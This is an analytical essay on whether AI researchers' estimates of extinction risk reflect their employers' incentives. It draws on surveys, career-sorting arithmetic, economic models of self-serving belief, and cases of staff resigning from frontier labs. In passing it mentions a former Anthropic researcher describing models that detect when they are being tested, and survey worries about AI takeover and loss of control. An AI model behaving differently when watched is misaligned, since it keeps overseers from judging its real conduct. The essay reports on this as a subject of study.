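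Opinion about slowing down may have changed more. In 2023, 35% of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 38% chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The increase may be real, given how much AI has advanced, but the questions also differ. The 2023 survey asked respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, whereas a halt to frontier AI would mainly affect a few companies. A professor might support a halt only if it spared her own laboratory. To provide evidence about incentives, a survey on slowing down would have to distinguish respondents who would lose money or work from those who would not.

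### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. They argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and they analysed 4,260 completed surveys. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories by hand.

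Only 3.4% named existential risk, the team's category for fears such as human extinction or a machine takeover. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and industry.

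Most researchers see at least a 5% chance of extinction, but only 3% of them worry about it most. These findings are compatible because a probability is supposed to depend only on how likely something is, while a chief worry also depends on how bad it would be, how soon it might happen and how much a person has read about it lately. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about AI flooding elections with false information if she thinks that is almost certain. Another may give extinction a 1% chance and still worry about it most, because nothing else would be as bad.

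Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey rated eleven possible problems, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem on the list. These researchers, whose median estimate for extinction was 5%, were also very worried about misinformation, as the London sample was. The 3% and 5% results are compatible, because researchers can consider extinction possible without worrying about it much.

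The share also depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (worries about whether AI will share human values or stay under human control) separately from existential risk, with 4.0% of answers. "Disempowerment" was also separate, with 1.0%, although the extinction question explicitly includes severe disempowerment. Adding these two categories to existential risk, along with those for advanced AI and unspecified safety worries, would bring the total to at most 12%, four times the figure in the headlines.

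Definitions can also make experts seem more alarmed than they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the opinions of 272 experts, collected in late 2025 over three rounds of questions. It concludes that if governments and companies carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks studied had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. This sounds much more alarming than a median of 5% for extinction, but the study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction.

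### Do gaps open where the employer's interest is direct?

Views on extinction risk may be the wrong place to look for the influence of money because, as the earlier comparison of interests showed, it isn't obvious whether a company gains or loses when people fear its products. A company's interest is clearer on the question of whether it may train its models on any publicly available text or image. Permission costs money, so an AI company benefits if it doesn't have to ask.

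O'Donovan and colleagues in London found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers on whether companies should need explicit permission from the original creator to train AI on their work. In academia, 47% said they should, compared with 43% in industry. Early coverage had suggested a gap. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reported that academics were especially likely to insist on permission, and that 25% of people working in the AI industry would allow unrestricted training, compared with 20% of the British public. The full paper gives one in four as the share of all its respondents who would allow unrestricted training, not only those in industry.

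More than four in ten industry researchers chose the answer that went against the industry's commercial interests, which should surprise its critics. This may be partly because many of them work for firms that don't train models on other people's books and pictures, or that own such material themselves. An engineer at a photo agency, for example, would have good reason to want AI developers to ask permission and pay.

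The team did find differences on other questions. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Almost none of them named environmental damage as their chief worry, compared with 2% of researchers at universities and research organisations. Both results suit an AI company. But researchers in firms were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or job losses (9% against 7%) as their chief worry, and it's hard to see how a company profits when its staff have either worry.

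Quoting only some of the differences can make the incentive explanation look either confirmed or refuted. With about fifty categories of worry to compare, two or three differences would pass the usual statistical threshold by chance. The results on hype and the environment were far beyond that threshold, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but only one of them suits employers.

The belief that the public worries too much deserves more attention because it concerns other people's opinions, not AI itself, so an employee can hold it without changing her own estimate of the danger. If interests do influence company staff, this belief may be one of the easier ways for that to happen, since it lets them discount outside criticism and still answer a survey about extinction as a professor would. A more innocent explanation is that people in firms may meet more customers with mistaken fears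 about AI.

Trust in companies is similarly divided by employer. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) surveyed 1,013 experts and found that those at universities were less confident than those at private companies that US companies would develop AI responsibly. Experts' interests, their access to private information, and their choice of employers that fit their beliefs could each produce this gap, and a one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

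Beliefs about the technology predicted worries better than employment did. The London team asked whether artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, is inevitable. About half of respondents said yes. Of those, 5% named existential risk or the control of AI as their chief worry, compared with 1% of those who rejected inevitability. Only 2% of those who thought it inevitable named hype, compared with 10% of those who did not. The group that thought it inevitable was also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This combination would be strange if everyone simply believed what suited them, but less so if people expect the technology to bring both large benefits and large harms.

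### The dispute over who pays for the surveys

Critics have also applied the incentive explanation to the surveys, because they suspect that researchers who depend on donors worried about AI will find that experts are worried too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI safety, paid for the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction question. It also placed the survey in the context of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. O'Donovan's team likewise describes AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk.

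Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the survey money goes to respondents, to attract people who would otherwise ignore the invitation. She thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then feel obliged to the donor to reintroduce it.

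The point about payments is good. The point about easy money is weaker, because money may be easy to find because donors like the results. A donor can also influence research without pressuring anyone, by choosing a team that already considers extinction worth asking about, just as technology companies can fund professors who already agree with them.

The survey's design is a better defence, because readers can check it without trusting Grace. Her team registered its analysis in advance. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so it gave people who worry about extinction no special reason to reply. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few unconcerned researchers can have quit when extinction came up. People who had thought about the subject only a little gave the same median, 5%, as the whole sample. The team also reported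 that the average chance researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, a result that donors worried about AI might not have welcomed.

The complaint about framing still stands. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave estimates lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but the team accepts that a similar effect could apply to them to some degree. So it would be unwise to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger. The comparison between employers is safer because academics and industry researchers read the same questions. A misleading question would create or hide a gap only if it misled one group more than the other.

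Grace criticises the London survey too. In her FAQ, she puts its response rate at 4%, against 15% for her own, and objects that the team apparently discarded a fifth of the completed surveys. The London team reports a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. It analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those it invited, after excluding incomplete surveys and those without recorded consent. The team offered no payment, and it acknowledges that people who enjoy answering questions about AI and society are unlikely to be perfectly typical.

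The two teams used different questions and different samples, and neither found a difference between academia and industry on existential risk. Their quarrel makes this shared result more credible, because one team's sympathies can't easily explain it. Grace's team wants more people to take extinction seriously. The London team thinks the subject already gets too much attention, and Karanam calls it an outgrowth of "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology".

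### Most of "industry" is not a frontier company

The main weakness of these comparisons is that "industry" includes anyone who does AI research at a company, whether they write software that recommends shoes or train new models at OpenAI. The accusations of bias are mostly about people who own millions of dollars in shares whose value depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. A researcher at a shoe retailer probably earns a good salary but doesn't own shares like that.

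A small group of frontier-company staff could hold extreme opinions without affecting the industry median. Suppose that ten of 100 industry researchers work at frontier companies, and that all ten put the chance of extinction at zero. The median for all 100 would then be the 45th percentile of the other ninety answers, instead of the 50th. In the full 2023 sample, AI Impacts found that the 45th percentile was 5%, the same as the median. If industry answers had a similar spread, the ten zeros would leave the industry median unchanged. Ten very high estimates would also leave it much the same.

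The surveys probably miss many frontier-company staff. Both teams found their samples through published papers, so employees whose work stays secret are unlikely to receive an invitation. Managers, lawyers and salespeople also hold shares, but they rarely write research papers. In the London sample, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the remaining 23% included government employees as well as people in firms. O'Donovan's team expects the problem to get worse as companies take over more of the field and have more reason to keep their research secret.

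Asking for volunteers from frontier companies would not solve this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how far a self-selected group can differ from the profession. Before an event at Harvard on the dangers of AI, audience members answered a question adapted from the 2023 extinction question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

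Palisade Research, a nonprofit, faced the same difficulty when it filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews when SMARTmania described the series. Palisade acknowledges that the sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. One of the twelve, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. The interviews show that some people inside frontier companies hold alarming opinions and will say so on camera, but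 not how many of their colleagues agree.

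## How beliefs shape the choice to join, stay or leave

Everyone Palisade interviewed had chosen to work at a frontier company, and some had later chosen to leave. Most presumably had opinions about AI before they applied. If people's beliefs affect whether they join and stay, that could explain some of the difference between insiders' and outsiders' views. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much.

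### How large a gap sorting can produce

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, 300 expect powerful AI soon and 700 don't. Frontier companies appeal more to those who expect it soon, so 20% of the 300 take jobs there, compared with 5% of the 700. The companies end up with 95 employees, 60 of whom (63%) expect powerful AI soon. Among the 905 researchers who work elsewhere, 240 (27%) expect it soon.

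Nobody in the example changed their mind, but an outsider who saw only the 63% and the 27% might suspect that owning shares and talking with colleagues had changed the staff's views. If people had joined regardless of their timelines, 30% of the staff would have started with short timelines, and nearly half of the others would have had to change their minds to reach 63%.

The calculation is simpler in odds. Among all 1,000 researchers, the odds of having a short timeline are 300 to 700, or about 0.43. People with short timelines are four times as likely to join, so the odds among staff are about 1.71, or a 63% share. If they were only twice as likely to join, their share of staff would still be 46%. Resignations can also raise the share. If 15 of the 35 employees with long timelines got tired of their colleagues' predictions and left, the share with short timelines would rise from 63% to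 75%.

### When sorting leaves no trace

People who believe advanced AI is dangerous may make different career choices, because they disagree about what to do. Some take jobs at frontier companies because they would rather the staff include worried people. Others refuse, and a few argue that even safety research at these companies does harm, because methods for inspecting and steering models also make the models easier to sell.

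Suppose 400 of the 1,000 researchers are worried. Half of them think they could help from inside the companies, and 15% of this group join. The other half don't want to take part in the companies' work, and only 5% of them join. The 600 unworried researchers join at a rate of 10%. The companies then employ 40 worried people and 60 unworried ones, so 40% of the staff are worried, the same share as in the whole profession.

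Belief had a large effect on careers in this example, since a worried researcher was three times as likely to join if she thought she could help. A survey that compared levels of worry would still find no difference between employers, but it would find one if it asked whether working at a frontier company makes the world safer. Of the worried employees, 75% would have joined because they thought they could help, while 47% of the worried people outside would think they could help.

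Equal averages could also hide motivated reasoning. If 15% of all 400 worried researchers joined, the companies would hire 60 of them, along with 60 unworried people, so half the staff would be worried at first. If 12 of the worried employees then talked themselves into believing everything would be fine, the share would fall to 40%, again matching the profession. This could explain the equal medians in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, though it would be quite a coincidence.

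### Overrating what one chooses

In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004), the economist Eric Van den Steen explains why even people who reason well should tend to be too optimistic about their own choices. In his model, people start with different opinions, and each picks the option she thinks is most likely to succeed. People overrate options as often as they underrate them, but a person is more likely to pick an option if she overrates it. As a result, people overrate the options they have picked more often than they underrate them.

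Suppose a graduate is choosing between two companies, each with a plan for keeping advanced AI under control, and each plan has a 50% chance of working. She is equally likely to guess 40% or 60% for each plan, and she joins the company whose plan she rates higher. Three times out of four, at least one of her guesses will be 60%, so her average estimate for the plan she chooses is 55%. With four companies to choose from, it is about 59%. Her guesses are right on average across all the plans, but she tends to be too optimistic about her employer's plan because she chose the company with the higher guess.

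Van den Steen's model suggests a second reason, besides money, why company staff might think their own employer handles the danger better than its rivals. Both explanations predict that the staff of each company will trust their own company most, so finding that they do would not show which explanation is right. People outside the companies also choose their work, so someone who makes a career of campaigning for a halt to AI probably overrates the chance that campaigns will work.

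Van den Steen's later model, in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010), concerns whole firms. When success depends on making the right decisions, people prefer to work with others who share their beliefs, because they expect them to decide correctly. This preference affects both whom managers hire and which employers applicants choose. Once people work together, they also learn from the same successes and failures, which brings their beliefs closer still. A frontier company could therefore begin as a group of fairly like-minded people and become more uniform over the years. Hiring and job choice sort people by the beliefs they already hold, whereas shared experience changes those beliefs, possibly through evidence that outsiders never see.

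### Coming to believe that a dangerous job is safe

George Akerlof and William Dickens described how jobs can shape beliefs in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). They assumed that people can partly choose their beliefs and dislike thinking that they took a foolish risk. A worker in a dangerous factory can live with fear, which makes every working day worse, or she can come to believe that the factory is safe. But if good safety equipment later becomes available, a worker who believes she is already safe won't buy it. In the model, she adopts the belief if living with the fear would be worse for her than the mistakes the belief would cause. Akerlof and Dickens concluded that a law requiring the equipment could leave such workers better off.

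A factory worker who wrongly thinks a machine is safe may lose her hand. If an engineer at a frontier AI company wrongly thinks its models are safe, the harm falls on everybody, and her private opinion barely changes the chance that it happens. The belief therefore comforts her while adding almost nothing to her own risk. So if Akerlof and Dickens were right about factories, comforting beliefs should be at least as common at AI companies.

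Yet many people there say openly that their work might kill everyone, which they wouldn't do if they had persuaded themselves that the job was safe. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has spent time among AI researchers in Silicon Valley, discussed with Qureshi, a podcast interviewer, how some of them believe this and build the technology anyway. But the comforting belief could take another form. An employee could think that AI is deadly but that her own work makes it less so, which would let her keep her self-respect while still being afraid.

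In Van den Steen's model, the optimist already holds her opinion when she takes the job, while the worker in Akerlof and Dickens's model acquires it afterwards. Under either model, a dangerous industry would be full of people who think their own part in it is fine, so the models can be distinguished only by whether people formed that opinion before or after taking the job.

### Why the most optimistic group builds first

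Sorting also affects which companies exist. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes the problem, which arises when any one of several groups can act alone and each has to judge for itself whether acting would be good.

Suppose that ten groups could build a certain kind of AI, and that building it would do more harm than good. Each group judges independently and has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it would be good. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is then 65%. Only groups that made the mistake would build, so the people working on the technology would badly underrate its harm even though the profession as a whole judged it well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that a group in this position take into account that the others have held back.

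Real AI companies read the same research and watch each other closely, so their errors overlap. If all ten groups always made the same mistake, the chance that any of them builds by mistake would be 10%, not 65%. The example also assumes that building is harmful. If it were beneficial, the groups that held back would be the mistaken ones. So critics of frontier companies can't use the curse to prove the builders wrong, but they can use it to argue that the builders' confidence is weak evidence that building is wise.

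The curse selects people with the most favourable view of *building AI themselves*. They will often be the people least worried about AI, because worry is a reason not to build. But a founder may be terrified of AI and still start a company because she thinks somebody more careless will otherwise build it first.

### Worried before they joined

Dario Amodei seems to be a founder of this kind. In the 2013 discussion that Alexander cites, Amodei debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. He wasn't working in the technology industry at the time. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety, in a team that was then just him and Paul Christiano. His worry came before this work and seems to have influenced his choice of it, as sorting by belief would predict.

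Yudkowsky was in the same conversation in 2013 and went on to argue that nobody should build such systems. He and Amodei shared a fear but made opposite choices, like the two halves of the worried group in the arithmetic above. If the incentive explanation applies to Amodei, it must therefore apply to his belief about whether to build these systems, which is where the two men differ. Owning billions of dollars' worth of Anthropic shares evidently hasn't stopped Amodei from worrying about AI, but it may have made it easier for him to think that the world needs Anthropic to build it.

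Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit and later estimated a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. In September 2026 he joined the board of a frontier AI company. If his view of the danger stayed roughly the same throughout, we could infer little about it from where he worked in a given year.

In 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5% that AI systems seeking power would cause a permanent catastrophe for humanity by 2070. Within about a year he had raised this to more than 10%. He moved to Anthropic, a frontier AI company, in late 2025, and wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he still gave a double-digit probability to the technology destroying humanity's future. Anthropic's staff normally receive shares, so he was joining a group with a large financial interest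 in lower estimates of the risk. If his estimate falls in the next few years, readers can measure the change against his earlier figures, but they won't be able to tell from the figures whether shares, colleagues or new evidence caused it.

An early record can also show that someone held a reassuring opinion before taking the job. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. Most people who work on AI safety disagree. Shah's opinion might seem to suit his employer, but he was already optimistic in 2019, when he was still a doctoral student at Berkeley. He told AI Impacts in an interview that year that there was roughly a 90% chance that things would go well without extra effort from people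 specially concerned about the long-term future. His relative optimism therefore didn't come from working at DeepMind, though it may have been one reason DeepMind wanted to hire him.

### Why worried people stay

Neel Nanda, also of Google DeepMind, explained in his Palisade interview why he stays although he puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. He would leave, SMARTmania reports, if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, the only person from Anthropic in the series, left because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. (Ladish went on to run Palisade.)

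A sincere person in Nanda's position would give the same reason. Akerlof and Dickens's model would also predict this belief, since it makes the job bearable without denying the danger. Honest and self-deceiving employees would be about equally likely to give this reason, so listeners learn almost nothing from it about which Nanda is. His research record is better evidence of whether the work reduces risk, because other people can check it.

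His colleague Mary Phuong raises a similar problem when she warns viewers to distrust her because the company pays her. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, an Italian article about the interviews, describes this as the most honest answer anyone gave to the charge of marketing, although not a conclusive one. Viewers who take her advice still have to decide which of her claims to distrust. Her Google salary gives her an obvious reason to believe that her own work is worthwhile, but a much less obvious reason to tell strangers that her employer's product could be catastrophic.

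Staff may also stay and keep quiet. In March 2024, TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* described a report commissioned by the US State Department and based on conversations with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Many of those who shared concerns in private expected to lose influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly. Their motive for self-censorship was to keep that influence, not to make money. An employee who believes she might one day persuade her managers to delay a dangerous model has a reason to keep quiet until then, even if she owns no shares.

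Messages written after Jacob Coxon's resignation suggest that a gap between private and public statements still existed in 2026. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. Another wrote that Coxon had said what everyone was already saying. These remarks count against the theory that staff talk about extinction only to impress the public, since they had apparently been talking about it in private. The remarks are weaker evidence of what everyone at Anthropic thinks, because an employee who found Coxon's post ridiculous might not have said so in that chat that day.

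Some staff have worked together to try to change their employers. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning about the dangers of advanced AI, as Burga (2024) reported in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*. Four of the thirteen signatories still worked at OpenAI, and all four withheld their names. The Straits Times reported that by September 2026, employees of several companies were meeting in encrypted chats and at private dinners. One effort was called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Some workers were urging executives to pause development until better safeguards existed.

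*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers as the rebellion's leaders. They may be more worried than their colleagues because they see more. But they can also speak out at less risk, because a company that fires a famous researcher loses her to a rival within days. A junior employee on a work visa could hold the same opinion and keep quiet. So the seniority of the people who speak up is weak evidence of whether seniority makes people worried.

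Some employees have reportedly changed their minds about safety while staying at their companies. According to an Axios report of 24 November 2026 relayed by Parekh, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most capable internal models, and some question whether to train new ones at all. The report came five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when its staff had more to gain than ever from selling new models. Motivated reasoning would have pushed them toward believing the models were safe. Private information is a better explanation, because outsiders hadn't seen the models that frightened employees. Influence from colleagues could also explain the change, since fear had been the main topic of conversation for two months. Axios relied on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but a small part of two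 companies with thousands of employees. People who are alarmed also have more reason than others to talk to a reporter.

### What leaving cost

Resignations impress people because they cost something, so the cost needs checking in each case.

Geoffrey Hinton was 75 when he left Google in 2023 and has said that his age was one of his reasons, so he probably didn't give up many years of salary. It is unclear how much other pay he gave up. He was already famous and didn't need another job, so his departure isn't good evidence of a large financial sacrifice.

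Daniel Kokotajlo took a clearer financial risk when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Kelsey Piper revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a *non-disparagement clause*, a promise never to criticise the company. People who refused to sign could lose shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused. Alexander writes that this could have cost him $2 million, and Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, also describes him as risking millions. After Piper's article, OpenAI said that it would not take away vested shares, so Kokotajlo may well have kept the money, but he couldn't count on this when he refused.

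Kokotajlo's refusal to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI is unusually informative because it separates his wish to speak from his wish to leave. A person who resigns may be tired, bored or on bad terms with a manager. Kokotajlo could have resigned for any of those reasons, signed, and kept his shares without risk. He put $2 million at risk only to keep the right to criticise. He had also formed his view before he took the job. *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), which he wrote before joining OpenAI, forecast rapid progress in AI year by year. He seems to have had a short timeline both when he joined and when he left.

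Nobody has published the value of Coxon's unvested Anthropic shares, though Alexander guesses they were worth millions. Some would have vested shortly before the company went public. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when a Stanford professor asked Coxon in November 2026 why he hadn't given up his OpenAI shares too, he called them "blood money" and said, "I like money, bro". A few days later he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, without naming any, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He has never disclosed the size of his OpenAI stake.

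His first answer isn't evidence that he was insincere about the danger, though many people found it ridiculous. He was campaigning for governments to slow the AI companies down, which would probably have reduced the value of his remaining OpenAI shares. Even if he kept them as insurance in case nobody listened to him, he could still have believed every word of his warning.

His reasons for leaving are less clear-cut than his post made them seem. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what pressure would make it do later. At Stanford he said he wasn't sure leaving had been right, because he might have had more effect by staying to do safety research, and he didn't rule out going back. Evan Hubinger, who also worked at Anthropic and endorsed Coxon's claim about what its staff believe, stayed. Their choices, like those of Amodei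 and Yudkowsky, show that people who share a fear of extinction can still disagree about where to work.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon's post contained no documents or specific incidents. This makes it less likely that private information explains Coxon's case. If secret results had convinced him, we would expect him to at least hint at them, unless a confidentiality agreement prevented it. The things he did describe, such as models detecting that they are being tested, were not secret.

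David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he had concluded that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough, but he isn't especially worried about extinction. Anyone who treats every resignation as a sign that the person thinks extinction is likely would therefore misread his. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers the same week. Employers also decide who stays, so a worried employee who has disappeared from a company's staff list may not have chosen to leave.

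Executives know that staff can leave, which may affect what they say. Coxon claimed at Stanford that frontier companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to avoid a mass exodus of employees. If he is right, some corporate warnings are meant mainly for the company's own staff rather than for customers or legislators. It would also mean that the staff's fear is real, since executives would otherwise gain nothing by pretending to share it.

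### Sincere people can be wrong

A costly resignation is good evidence that someone means what she says. A person who only pretended to fear AI would have little reason to risk $2 million for the right to say so. It isn't proof, because she might gain fame, a new career or the admiration of friends, but most people would value these less than the money. How much weight her statement deserves in an argument about AI is a separate question.

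Giving up a job or money out of fear of advanced AI doesn't show that the fear is correct. In 2011, followers of the American preacher Harold Camping left their jobs and spent their savings because he had told them that Judgement Day would come on 21 May. They were sincere, but the prediction was false. AI researchers have much better evidence than Camping's followers had, but the size of their sacrifice adds nothing to that evidence.

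We also can't tell from resignations how common a view is. Alexander mentions dozens of people who have left AI companies to warn about the dangers. If 30 of them had come from a company the size of Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees, they would be less than 0.6% of the staff. The rest might agree with them and stay to help, disagree completely, or never think about it.

The unilateralist's curse applies to speaking out as well as to building AI. Many Anthropic employees could have posted what Coxon posted. He was probably among those who rated the benefits of posting highest, and he may have overrated them. His colleagues may have stayed silent earlier only because they thought a public resignation wouldn't help, so their silence doesn't mean they thought he was wrong about AI.

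### The people nobody hears from

Most people who change jobs don't write about it, so the public can't tell from published statements what share of a company's former employees were alarmed about AI when they left. Suppose that 100 employees leave a company in a year, 20 of them alarmed. If five of those 20 publish warnings and nobody else writes anything, the public hears only from alarmed former employees. If a contract stops the five from publishing, the public hears from nobody, even though 20% of those who left were alarmed in both cases.

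A non-disparagement clause is worse than general silence because it blocks criticism but still allows former employees to praise the company. While OpenAI enforced such terms, the lack of criticism from people who had left was therefore almost no evidence of their opinions. Dropping the clause doesn't remove every reason for silence. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that someone who loses her job may also lose large future payouts. Insiders also complained in 2024 that the company's confidentiality agreements seemed to require its permission before they could approach a regulator. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent this, and it published a whistleblowing policy that October. But concerns raised under the policy go through the legal team that would have to defend the company against them.

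People who never joined are even harder to find. A researcher who turned down an early job at Anthropic because she disapproved of it may have given up more money than anyone mentioned above who resigned in protest and whose losses are known, but journalists have no reason to call her. The same is true of someone who refused because she thought the company's fears were silly.

Collections of interviews and resignation letters will nearly always miss people who stay and grow less worried. An engineer who fears advanced AI might join a safety team, spend two years watching models do roughly what people tell them, and relax. She would have no reason to resign and nothing dramatic to announce, and she might avoid telling her colleagues if they would think less of her. Her change of mind could come from motivated reasoning or from good evidence, and it would be very useful to know which is more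 common.

### Following people from job to job

The obvious remedy is to ask the same people the same questions in confidence every year, even after they change jobs. Information about job moves already exists. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks engineers' moves between AI companies, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining talent while Google DeepMind was losing it (Fortune, 2026). But we lack a record of what those engineers believed before and after they moved. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* mentions a survey of frontier-company employees about speaking out, so at least some of them will answer questions from outsiders.

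Suppose that researchers who move to frontier companies lower their estimates of extinction risk from 10% to 6% over two years, while similar researchers who stay at universities go from 10% to 9%. The difference of three percentage points is a first estimate of the job's effect. It could be misleading if the movers were already becoming less worried and took the job for that reason. To check, the survey would need at least two answers from each person before the move. If the movers' estimates were already falling between those answers, part of the difference would come from who chose to move. The survey would also have to ask separately about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

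Even a clear result wouldn't show whether shares, colleagues or unpublished evidence had changed people's minds. To separate these influences, the survey could use events that affect only one of them. When an employee's shares vest, or when she sells them, her financial interest changes immediately, but she still has the same colleagues and sees the same AI models. If a frontier company buys a start-up, the start-up's engineers end up working there without having applied. Van den Steen's first model gives no reason to expect those engineers to overrate their new employer, since they didn't choose it. Akerlof and Dickens's model suggests that they would adopt comforting beliefs if they decided to stay.

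Such a study would take years and would need the trust of people who have signed strict contracts. In the meantime, dated public statements are a rough substitute. Amodei, Carlsmith, Shah and Kokotajlo all put some of their views on record before joining a frontier company, and in each case the record shows that they held their main opinion before they took the job. But all four are unusually articulate and were writing or talking about the future of AI before most of the world took an interest. An engineer who had never thought about the subject before being recruited would be a much better test of how the job affects belief, because she would have had no earlier opinion to protect.

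## Experiments on whether interests distort forecasts

It is hard to find engineers who had no opinion about AI until a company recruited them, but experimenters can put people in a similar position. They pick a question that participants have hardly thought about, randomly assign who will profit from which answer, and compare what the groups come to believe. Because the groups are random, sorting by belief can't explain a difference between them, and neither can private information if everyone sees the same evidence.

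### Arguing an assigned side

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people play the two sides of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Both players read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, then predicted how much a judge who had read the same material would award. They earned money for accurate predictions. In an earlier version with 160 people and no payment for accuracy, those on the motorcyclist's side predicted an award $14,527 higher than those on the driver's side.

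The 1995 experiment also varied when players learned their roles, with some pairs told before they read the testimony and others only afterwards. The two players' predictions were much further apart when they knew their roles before reading. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022), which puts several laboratory studies on a common scale, reports the effect of this timing as 0.93 standard deviations, from a sample of 94. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and found an effect of 0.39. The effect on what players considered a fair settlement also shrank, from 1.09 to 0.65. So the bias seems to be real, but about half as large as first reported.

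It mattered when players learned their roles, which suggests that an interest affects how people take in evidence. If players had only been saying whatever helped their case, the timing shouldn't have made much difference. An engineer who first reads about AI safety after joining a frontier company is like a player who knows her role from the start, while a colleague who read the same papers as a student, with no job in prospect, is more like a player who learned it later.

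The players did not necessarily believe what they wanted to believe. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, points out that they may have concentrated on the arguments they would need in the negotiation, then based their predictions on what they remembered best. Similarly, an engineer whose job is to make a model useful might know its successes far better than its failures. If another career would have led her to another opinion, the incentive explanation would still be true of her, but she would not be guilty of motivated reasoning.

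Debating competitions allow a test outside the laboratory because the organisers already assign sides by lot. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions between 2019 and 2021. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions just before speaking. For a motion to regret the free movement of people in the EU, for example, they estimated the probability that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 poll thought Europe's zone without border checks had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

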